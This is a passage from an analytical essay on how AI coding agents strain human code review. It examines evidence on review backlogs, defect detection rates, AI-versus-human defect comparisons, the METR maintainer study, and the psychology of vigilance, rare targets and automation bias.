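Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe a similar strain on review there in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Over a year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9 percent, and changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending.

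Meta responded by deliberately letting more changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, selects changes that look safe, checks them automatically and merges those that pass, while riskier ones still go to human reviewers. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes that went through RADAR were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that gap could come from selection, since RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. A better comparison would be with similar low-risk changes that people reviewed. The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change "by over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

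The total backlog shows little about who has to clear it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source projects owned by Microsoft after June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It compared projects in the programming languages that the preview officially supported with projects in other languages. The developers who had previously contributed least gained the most, making 43.5 percent more commits (saved sets of edits) and submitting 17.7 percent more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own.

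Xu and colleagues conclude that AI shifts maintenance onto the people with the most expertise. The direction is plausible, and they also found that contributions needed 2.4 percent more rework before a project accepted them. But a 6.5 percent increase in reviewing seems too small to explain a 19 percent drop in commits, unless each review took much longer or core developers also committed less for other reasons. The tool they studied was also primitive by current standards. A modern agent can submit a whole change to a project its user barely knows, which could easily worsen the imbalance.

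Vulnerability reports also take up maintainers' attention. Xu and colleagues note that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed it. Someone had to read each report to find out that it was worthless.

### From merged code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced AI's effect from the writing of code to its release. Quartz (2026) reports that the study combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, conversational assistants and autonomous agents. Autocomplete raised the volume of code that developers submitted for review by about 40 percent, and adding assistants brought the increase to 140 percent. Releases grew far less. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026)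 reports 741 percent more code written and 20 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links, meaning human steps that hold back everything after them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0.25 the answer is not very easily. In the standard formula, if AI effort A and human effort H carry equal weight and both start at 1, output is

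(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and making A infinite raises it by only 26 percent. The example assumes equal weights, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as the work needs some human effort. This is close to Amdahl's law. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (muratbuffalo, 2026) reasonably objects that the study's hierarchy of production stages is too neat for software engineering, and then recasts the study in terms of that law. The estimate also covers all human effort, including deciding what to build and testing it, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from review.

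Release counts can also miss changes in how much code a team ships. A team that releases every second Friday makes 26 releases a year however much code goes into each one. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by looking at four app marketplaces, where they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Usage depends on what people want as well as on what developers ship, so it can stay flat even when the software improves.

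Scheduled releases also give a reason to doubt much of the concern about review. If most teams release finished changes in batches, a change that clears review on Tuesday instead of Monday will usually reach users on the same day either way. On this view, slow review does little harm, and the release schedule is the real constraint.

When a team releases on a fixed schedule, slower review doesn't change the release date of most changes, but it still raises the average delay. Suppose a team releases every ten working days, and changes become ready for review evenly over that period. If review takes two days instead of one, nine in ten changes still make the same release, and the other waits ten more working days. The average delay therefore rises by one day, as it would if the team released each change as soon as it passed review. Teams can avoid this delay by finishing their work well before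 the cut-off, but then they have already allowed time for slow review in their plans.

Batching also does nothing for a team that receives more changes than it can review. If 12 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10, about 100 are ready for each fortnightly release and 20 more join the backlog. The objection holds only when a later stage has less capacity than review. If the testers who prepare a release can handle just 8 changes a day, faster review only leaves more changes waiting to be tested. Some teams, especially those with long manual testing, are surely in that position and should fix testing first. But the objection can't explain why the firms in Chen and Stratton's data took 56 percent longer to approve a change, since approval comes before release. Batching may even add to that delay. Developers hurry to submit changes before the cut-off, so reviewers receive them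 in bursts and have the least time to read them just before release.

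## Which defects reviewers find and which they miss

How much harm an unread change does depends on what a reader would have found in it. We can estimate how many defects escape with a short formula:

E = N·d·(1 − c·p).

Authors submit N changes with an average of d defects each, or N·d defects in total. Reviewers examine a share c of the changes and find a share p of the defects in them (the detection rate), so review removes a share c·p of all defects. The number of defects that escape is E = N·d·(1 − c·p).

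Suppose a team submits 100 changes with an average of 0.2 defects each, reviews 90 percent of them and finds half of the defects in those it reviews. Eleven of the 20 defects escape. The team then doubles its output to 200 changes but reviews only 70 percent of them, and finds only 40 percent of the defects in those because its reviewers are reading faster. About 29 of the 40 defects escape. If review had stayed as good as before, 22 would have escaped, so most of the increase comes from volume. Higher volume alone does not change the number of escaped defects per change, which is one reason a flat revert rate is weak reassurance.

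More careful review can't make up for low coverage. At 70 percent coverage, 12 defects would escape even if reviewers found every defect in the changes they examined, which is more than escaped before the team doubled its output. If c and p stayed at their new values, d would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.08 to bring the number of escaped defects back to 11.

The formula assumes that all defects are equally serious, that authors fix whatever reviewers find, and that unread changes are as risky as the others. It overstates the loss for a team that skips only trivial edits and probably understates it for one that skips the long, tedious changes.

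A team can get N and c from its logs, but d and p are much harder to learn.

### Reading speed and change size at Cisco

The most familiar advice on how fast to read code comes from a study at the network-equipment maker Cisco. SmartBear, which sells review software, analysed 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. The data came from its own tool, Code Collaborator, according to Ganssle, an engineer who reviewed SmartBear's book about the study. SmartBear's AgileConnection article, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reports that defect density (the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines) dropped dramatically when a review covered more than 200 lines. It recommends a limit of 200 to 400 lines per review.

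An anonymous summary on Cacher, a site for sharing code snippets, gives the usual advice that reviewers do best below 300 lines an hour, do reasonably well up to 500, and miss a significant share of defects above that. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change was 61 lines after output had doubled. Reviewing a change of that size takes about 12 minutes at 300 lines an hour, and would have taken twice as long in Fagan's inspection meetings.

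Defect density measures how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines, not what share of the existing defects they found. If reviewers find three defects in a 100-line change and three in a 600-line change, the density falls from 30 per thousand lines to 5. They may have read the larger change carelessly, or it may have been mostly routine code with few defects. Reviewers also chose their own speed, and people tend to read easy code quickly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the same change to many reviewers and vary how long they had.

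The study also defined defects broadly. According to Conley's blog post about it, they included any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name could count. SmartBear took its counts from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews because it did not consider the defect records in its database wholly reliable. AgileConnection's article gives the conclusions without the statistical methods and refers readers to the book. It is still plausible that people find fewer defects when they read a lot of code quickly, but the thresholds of 200 lines and 300 lines an hour are rules of thumb, and we can't use them to work out p.

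### Three planted faults

Researchers who plant defects in code themselves know how many there are to find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The researchers told participants that the study was about code review and did not mention security.

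Every version of the change contained a corner-case bug, which is a fault that appears only for unusual inputs, and one of two security flaws. In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID directly into a database query, which lets an attacker type in their own commands. This is SQL injection, a textbook example. In the other, the program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

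| Planted fault | Found in the first review | Found after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 |
| Corner-case bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | None |

(The paper's text gives 18 percent for the unchecked quantity, but its own counts give 21. The paper also describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found. That is a ratio of odds, and the detection rate was about three times as high.)

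Both security flaws came from unchecked input and were visible in the code on the screen. Participants who found the SQL injection often said they had seen the pattern before. The unchecked quantity has no such familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to think to check what happens if the number is negative. Nine of the people who missed it said they had focused on other aspects of the code, and eight had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaws.

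The detection rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults. If a change set contained ten faults as easy to find as the SQL injection and ten as hard as the unchecked quantity, reviewers would find about 43 percent of them and miss about 11. If a program analyser removed all the easy ones beforehand, the reviewers' detection rate would drop to 21 percent even though they were reading just as well, but only about eight faults would escape.

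These percentages may not apply directly to a workplace. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and a regular colleague could catch more because they might know that the holiday system handles negative numbers badly. But Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who wrote no remarks, which could make the percentages too high for real teams, where many changes are approved without comment.

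### What comments reveal about detection

Evidence from real workplaces is mostly about the comments reviewers write. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that about 15 percent of review comments at Microsoft indicated a possible defect and at least half concerned long-term maintainability. Bacchelli and Bird had found a share of defect comments very close to 15 percent in their own Microsoft sample. But the 2015 paper is a two-page abstract for a talk and does not explain how the comments were classified.

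The paper's title overstates its finding because, as Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects, the share of comments about bugs doesn't measure the detection rate. When 15 of 100 comments point out real defects, the reviewers did very well if the code contained 16 defects and badly if it contained 150.

What reviewers find also depends on what counts as a defect. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect the software's visible behaviour. An engineer who has to modify the code next year will probably care about these defects, even if a manager worried about outages ignores them.

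Czerwonka and colleagues also found that code authors considered only 33 percent of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, but 67 percent by the reviewer's third review of it. If more useful comments indicate better detection, a company that reassigns engineers to unfamiliar code to clear a backlog should expect a lower p for their first few reviews. Comments were also less useful in reviews of 20 or more files, which supports the general direction of the Cisco results.

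### Experiments with AI-written code

To measure p for agent-authored changes, researchers would need to have agents write realistic changes, establish which defects those changes contain, and then have professionals review them. There seems to be no good experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this and reports a detection rate for whole changes, though several come close.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four short pieces of code. Three contained two or four planted bugs, and the fourth, generated by AI, contained none. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer. They measured ratings and counted comments, but did not report how many bugs people found. Some participants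 left no comments even on the faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's work. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code, so reviewers elsewhere might react differently to the AI label. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that engineers who are used to AI will examine a change more critically just because it has an AI label.

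In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent when the code was more complex, but their eyes moved across the code in much the same way. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They deliberately did not score fault detection in their own study, so we don't know whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

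The clearest recent figures come from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which covers individual postconditions rather than whole code changes. A postcondition is a statement that should be true after a function has run, such as "the list is now sorted". Programmers in the study judged postconditions written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind coding agents. They recognised 73.9 percent of the correct ones as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. For one function, 92 percent judged the correct postcondition rightly, but only 10 percent judged the incorrect one rightly. Across the study, programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

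At such rates, if 10 of 100 postconditions were wrong, programmers would reject about five of the wrong ones but also 23 of the correct ones. About 7 percent of the 72 or so they accepted would still be wrong, a small improvement on the 10 percent if nobody had checked. Programmers reviewing a whole change have more context and can run the code, so they may do better.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which paid contractors reviewed code with inserted bugs. They took a median of 50 minutes per task and caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. The paper attributes this mainly to short reviews, gaps in domain knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks, and warns that the contractors do not represent the best that people can do. Their results are not a fair measure of how a senior engineer would do when reviewing her own team's code.

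The values of 0.5 and 0.4 in the example at the start of this section are therefore assumptions. They lie within the range of the planted-fault results, but nobody has shown that they are typical of professionals reviewing an agent's work.

### Faults that are hard to see on the page

Some faults are hard to find because the information a reviewer needs is not in the lines that changed. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, which covers a survey by New Relic, lists edge cases, concurrency, outdated library calls and complex state changes as weak spots of AI-written code. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits if people think reading code is not enough, but there are good reasons to expect these faults to be hard to catch by reading.

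To find an edge case, a reviewer has to think of an input that the code doesn't mention. Concurrency faults are harder to find, because every line can be correct and the result can still depend on timing. If two administrators press the export button at the same moment and both requests write to the same temporary file, one of them may download the other's data. A reviewer reads the steps of a routine in one order, from top to bottom, but two simultaneous runs of a five-step routine can interleave in 252 orders, and perhaps only a handful of those go wrong.

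Reviewers can miss needless duplication because a diff doesn't show unchanged files. If an agent writes a new function for formatting dates when the codebase already has one, the diff shows a working function but not the existing one in another file. An engineer may later fix a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives a duplicated routine as an example of a bad suggestion that people accept, and a missing error handler or test as an example of an omission they overlook. He links both kinds of mistake to excessive trust in automated systems.

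Other faults are wrong only because they break a rule that comes from outside the software. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted several of these in code and tested AI reviewers on them. One function was tidy and consistent, but it scheduled aircraft maintenance when a part had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either limit should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from zero to 100 percent depending on the rule. People would presumably vary just as much, since an aviation engineer might see the maintenance error at once and a capable web developer might approve it. A specification that stated the rule would help both.

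AI reviewers also have more trouble with the bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs from the history of real projects and checked whether AI systems could find them in the pull requests that introduced them. The best system caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, but 64.2 percent of those found only afterwards. Bugs were harder to catch when finding them required reasoning about distant parts of the code, or when the pull request was large and mixed several kinds of change. This suggests that some bugs are hard for any reviewer to find, so a second reviewer may catch a smaller share of the bugs the first one missed than of bugs in general.

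AI-written code may also look better than it is. ITPro reports that in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 61 percent of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. That figure reflects their opinions. Reviewers often take clumsy naming and inconsistent style as signs that an author was careless, and those signs are less useful when an agent writes every change neatly.

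### Whether AI-written code has more defects

A higher d would make everything in the formula worse. The most familiar estimate is CodeRabbit's, which LeadDev repeats as AI-generated pull requests having "1.7x more issues" than human ones, usually taken to mean 1.7 times as many. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells automated review. A more basic problem is that an issue raised in review is not the same as a defect.

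The number of comments on a change is roughly

comments = d·p + s + f,

where d·p is the number of defects the reviewer finds, s is the number of suggestions about style, naming or documentation, and f is the number of false alarms. Suppose human changes average one real defect found and five other comments, while AI changes average one and 9.2. The AI changes then have 1.7 times as many comments and exactly the same number of known defects. A stricter reviewer, or a more talkative one, can also raise the ratio without any difference in the code.

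Larger pull requests can also raise the number of comments. The median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied also grew by a factor of about 1.7. If reviewers had kept making the same number of comments per line, they would have made about 1.7 times as many on the median pull request. A fair comparison would adjust for size and task difficulty, and would have someone confirm each issue without knowing who wrote the code.

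Other evidence from review has similar limits. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code. The extra rounds mean more work for reviewers, but they don't necessarily mean the code had more bugs. The paper also notes that reviewers of agents' pull requests often raised documentation, refactoring and style as well as testing and security.

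Security scans look for defects without relying on a human reviewer. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that the program analyser Semgrep flagged vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits, where users leave the coding to the agent, at 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits and 3.2 times the rate for commits on which people and agents collaborated. These figures imply that collaborative commits had only about 1.2 times the human-only rate. People who stay involved may prevent most of the extra vulnerabilities, or they may take on different work. Semgrep's warnings are also not confirmed defects, and an analyser may detect some kinds of insecure code more easily than others.

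*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45 percent of AI-generated samples failed security tests. That rate is alarming, but we can't tell whether AI does worse than people without knowing how often people fail on the same tasks. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of human and AI code in Python and Java. The AI code had more high-risk vulnerabilities, unused constructs and leftover debugging code, while the human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. The models included ChatGPT and early coding models, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can run their own tests.

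The best approach may be to track which merged changes later cause bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the human- or agent-written changes that had introduced the bugs. It reports a decline in bugs over time and suggests that better agents or more experienced reviewers may be the reason. However, there has been less time to find bugs in recent changes, so unless every change was followed for the same length of time, some decline would appear even if nothing had improved. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites related work in which people modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the modifications were corrections. That could mean agent-written code had more bugs, or just that people made fewer modifications of other kinds.

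Even perfect records of later failures could not separate the quality of the code from the quality of its review. Suppose human and agent-authored changes have the same defect rate, d, and reviewers find half the defects in whatever they examine. If they examine 90 percent of the human changes and 50 percent of the agents', then 55 percent of the human defects escape and 75 percent of the agents' do. Agent-authored changes would cause 1.36 times as many failures, even though the code was equally good. New Relic reports that AI-written code causes nearly twice as many critical runtime failures as human code reviewed by a colleague. That comparison has this problem, because Help Net Security also reports that most of the teams surveyed often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

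It is reasonable to believe that code from largely unsupervised agents has had more security flaws. There isn't enough evidence to put a single multiplier on d, and any multiplier would probably be outdated within a few model releases.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Many teams rely on tests to catch what reviewers miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system writes a fix and an automated grader runs tests on it.

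Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

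After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these agents' test-passing patches. Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, or did not really fix it. The tests missed these last two kinds of defect, so a team that merged every passing patch would have shipped them.

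We can't calculate a detection rate from the rejections. Maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some of their decisions must be matters of taste. They rated the average human patch as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so many of these disagreements were probably about finishing touches. No one established how many defects the maintainers missed in the patches they accepted, either.

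Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. To look for this problem, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but even if overly strict tests were common, they would not explain why maintainers rejected patches that had passed.

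METR helped the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, but other conditions put the agents at a disadvantage. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A second attempt might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable, but someone would have had to review each of them again.

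## How fatigue, trust and rarity weaken attention

In the experiments with planted faults, people read a few pieces of code with plenty of faults to find, whereas a reviewer at work may read changes all day, most of them good. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, mostly with people who watch radar screens, cockpit displays and X-rays. They found that attention fades over a long watch, and that people overlook things that rarely appear and rely too heavily on machines that are usually right. People also lose skills they stop using. Reading a program is quite different from watching a radar screen, so these findings may apply only partly to code.

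### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial, and to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, by about 10 to 15 percent, and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

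Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports that observers' performance recovered fully when they rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes. It also improved sharply after a telephone call an hour into the watch encouraged them to try harder. Warning them in advance about a dangerous period, when they should expect more signals, made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the call's effect to the interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. If they are right, engineers reviewing AI code would benefit much more from a rest than from being told to be extra careful.

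Psychologists still disagree about why tired observers miss signals. The observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, want stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that the last is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two, because someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones.

A bug stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, unlike Mackworth's signal, which was gone in a second. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving on an empty highway, from the more active attention that city traffic demands. Reading an unfamiliar 300-line change is more like city driving, while approving forty routine updates in a row is more like highway driving. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* warns that many laboratory vigilance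 tasks are boring and undemanding, so it is hard to generalise from them to office work. Network-defence analysts may be a better comparison. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they investigate large numbers of security alerts one by one, although most are false alarms. Fagan observed that code inspection teams found fewer errors after about two hours, but he did not test this in a controlled experiment.

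### Rare faults

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent and stopped searching the empty pictures much sooner. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found this low-prevalence effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions.

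When faults are rare, it is often sensible for a reviewer to be more sceptical of apparent ones. Suppose a suspicious-looking line appears in 80 percent of faulty changes and 10 percent of sound ones. If a fifth of all changes are faulty, a change with such a line has a 67 percent chance of being faulty. If only 1 percent are faulty, the chance is 7 percent, and a busy reviewer might reasonably let the change through. But if she does this every time, she will also let through most of the faulty changes.

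The effect also seems to occur among experts doing their normal jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancers made up only about 1 percent of all the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12 percent, even though a session that long should have tired them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

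The clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the rarity of cancer. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from non-targets) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report cancer, the simplest version of the model predicts that their false alarm rate would have fallen from 27 percent to about 10 percent, but it fell only to 20 percent. The samples are small, but this suggests that something about routine clinical work also made it harder to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

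Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but there was no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Reluctance increased more in experiments where people were told after every decision whether they were right. Code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, if at all, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. Smaller studies also found larger effects, a common sign of publication bias.

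Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. When one category became rarer, they started counting more borderline items as part of it. Code reviewers with few real bugs to report might likewise start objecting to trivial things.

Some misses also come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are slips they can correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to attention drifting away from the task. If that holds up, rarity and long watches both cause misses partly by letting attention drift. More effort doesn't reliably prevent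 them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

These tasks all involve searching a picture, whereas a code reviewer has to work out what a program will do and can't find most faults by recognising a shape. Defects in agents' code are also not very rare yet. Most of the low-prevalence experiments had targets in 2 to 5 percent of cases, while METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The effect is more likely to matter first for kinds of fault that are rare, such as a missing permission check, which a reviewer may see once a year even if badly named variables turn up every day.

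### Fewer defects, but a larger share missed

If agents improve, their defects will become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. Even so, reviewers will usually miss fewer defects in total. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues found, people reading 1,000 mammograms would miss 60 cancers if 500 were present (12%) and three if 10 were present (30%).

As long as people review every change, more defects escape only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of defects falls. The figures in this table are invented.

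| Situation | Changes | Defects | Share missed | Found | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 200 | 40% | 120 | 80 |
| Half as many defects per change | 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Half as many, but far less care | 1,000 | 100 | 85% | 15 | 85 |
| Half as many, but three times the output | 3,000 | 300 | 60% | 120 | 180 |
| A tenth as many defects per change | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 | 18 |

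If a team misses 40 percent of defects, a fall of at least 60 percent in defects per change guarantees that no more will escape per change than before, even if its reviewers stop reading and miss every remaining defect. A team that misses only 8 percent would need a 92 percent fall for the same guarantee.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If those rates held at exactly 1 percent and 0.15 percent, then in 100,000 searches players would miss 80 of the 1,000 common items and about 110 of the 150 rare ones. Total misses can therefore rise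 as items become rarer, but only over a narrow range in this example, because below about 0.11 percent players would miss fewer than 80 rare items. The rare items were also different from the common ones and may have been harder to see.

In the table, higher output still leads to the most escaped defects. But 18 escaped defects could do more harm than 80 if the agent has stopped making typing errors but still misunderstands who is allowed to see customer data.

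As defects become rarer, reviewers also need much more time to find each one. If each review takes 12 minutes, the 1,000 changes take 200 hours. At the start, reviewers find a defect every hour and 40 minutes. In the last row, they find one every 100 hours. Staying alert would be hard under those conditions, and a manager could reasonably ask whether the time would be better spent elsewhere.

### Machines that are usually right

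People who use a reliable machine tend to check it less. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two versions of this problem. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is giving too much weight to a machine's advice, which leads people to overlook problems it didn't flag or follow wrong recommendations. The paper concludes that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent bias.

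The standard example is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but occasionally failed to point out an event. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3 percent of the same events, which were plainly visible on the gauges. Many students with the aid also followed its advice when the gauges showed it was wrong.

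People may still be better off with an aid. If an aid flags nine events in ten and the operator misses 41 percent of the rest, together they miss about 4 percent, barely more than the 3 percent the unaided students missed. Code reviewers miss far more than 3 percent of defects on their own, so an aid has much more room to help them. The danger is greatest for the kinds of fault the aid can't detect at all, since people may stop looking for those too.

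In code review, the closest equivalent of the flight aid is probably the row of green ticks from the tests and the automated reviewer, which signals that something reliable has already checked the change. A notice that an AI wrote the code is different because it might make reviewers more relaxed if they trust the tool, or more suspicious if they don't.

### Gaze on AI-labelled code

The eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues tested the effect of such a notice by putting AI labels on code that people had written. Each of the 32 practitioners reviewed four files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Two of the four files had labels naming a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels and the order of the files, so that different people saw the same passage with and without a label and any difference had to come from the label. They invited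 participants to a study of code review without mentioning AI.

The label added about five seconds to the 15 or so that people normally spent looking at a six-line passage, and it added 15 seconds for a 25-line passage. It made no real difference for very short passages. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since long jumps suggest skimming, and found that the label hardly changed the distance.

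This counts against the claim that reviewers look less carefully at code just because AI wrote it. If they did, they should have spent less time looking at the labelled passages, or their eyes should have jumped further, and neither happened. But more time isn't necessarily a sign of suspicion. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some of them looked back and forth between the two to check whether the code matched the prompt. Being able to make that comparison may have kept them looking longer, whoever they thought had written the code.

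The experiment also doesn't show what happens after months of reviewing. Complacency develops from experience with a machine that keeps being right, and none of the participants had any experience with CodeForgeAI. They had no queue of other work, and they knew that a camera was tracking their eyes. The order of the files had no detectable effect on how long they looked, so there was no sign of fatigue within the hour. But four short files are a light load. A label may also lose its effect at a company where 90 percent of changes carry one.

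### Feeling tired and missing faults

Employers should care if surveys show that reviewers feel exhausted, but surveys can't show that reviewers are finding fewer faults, because people judge their own attention poorly. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had reviewed the code labelled as AI-generated more thoroughly, but they had only looked at it for longer. One test manager said he trusted AI code more than human code and paid it little attention unless he had time to spare, yet he too spent longer on the labelled passages.

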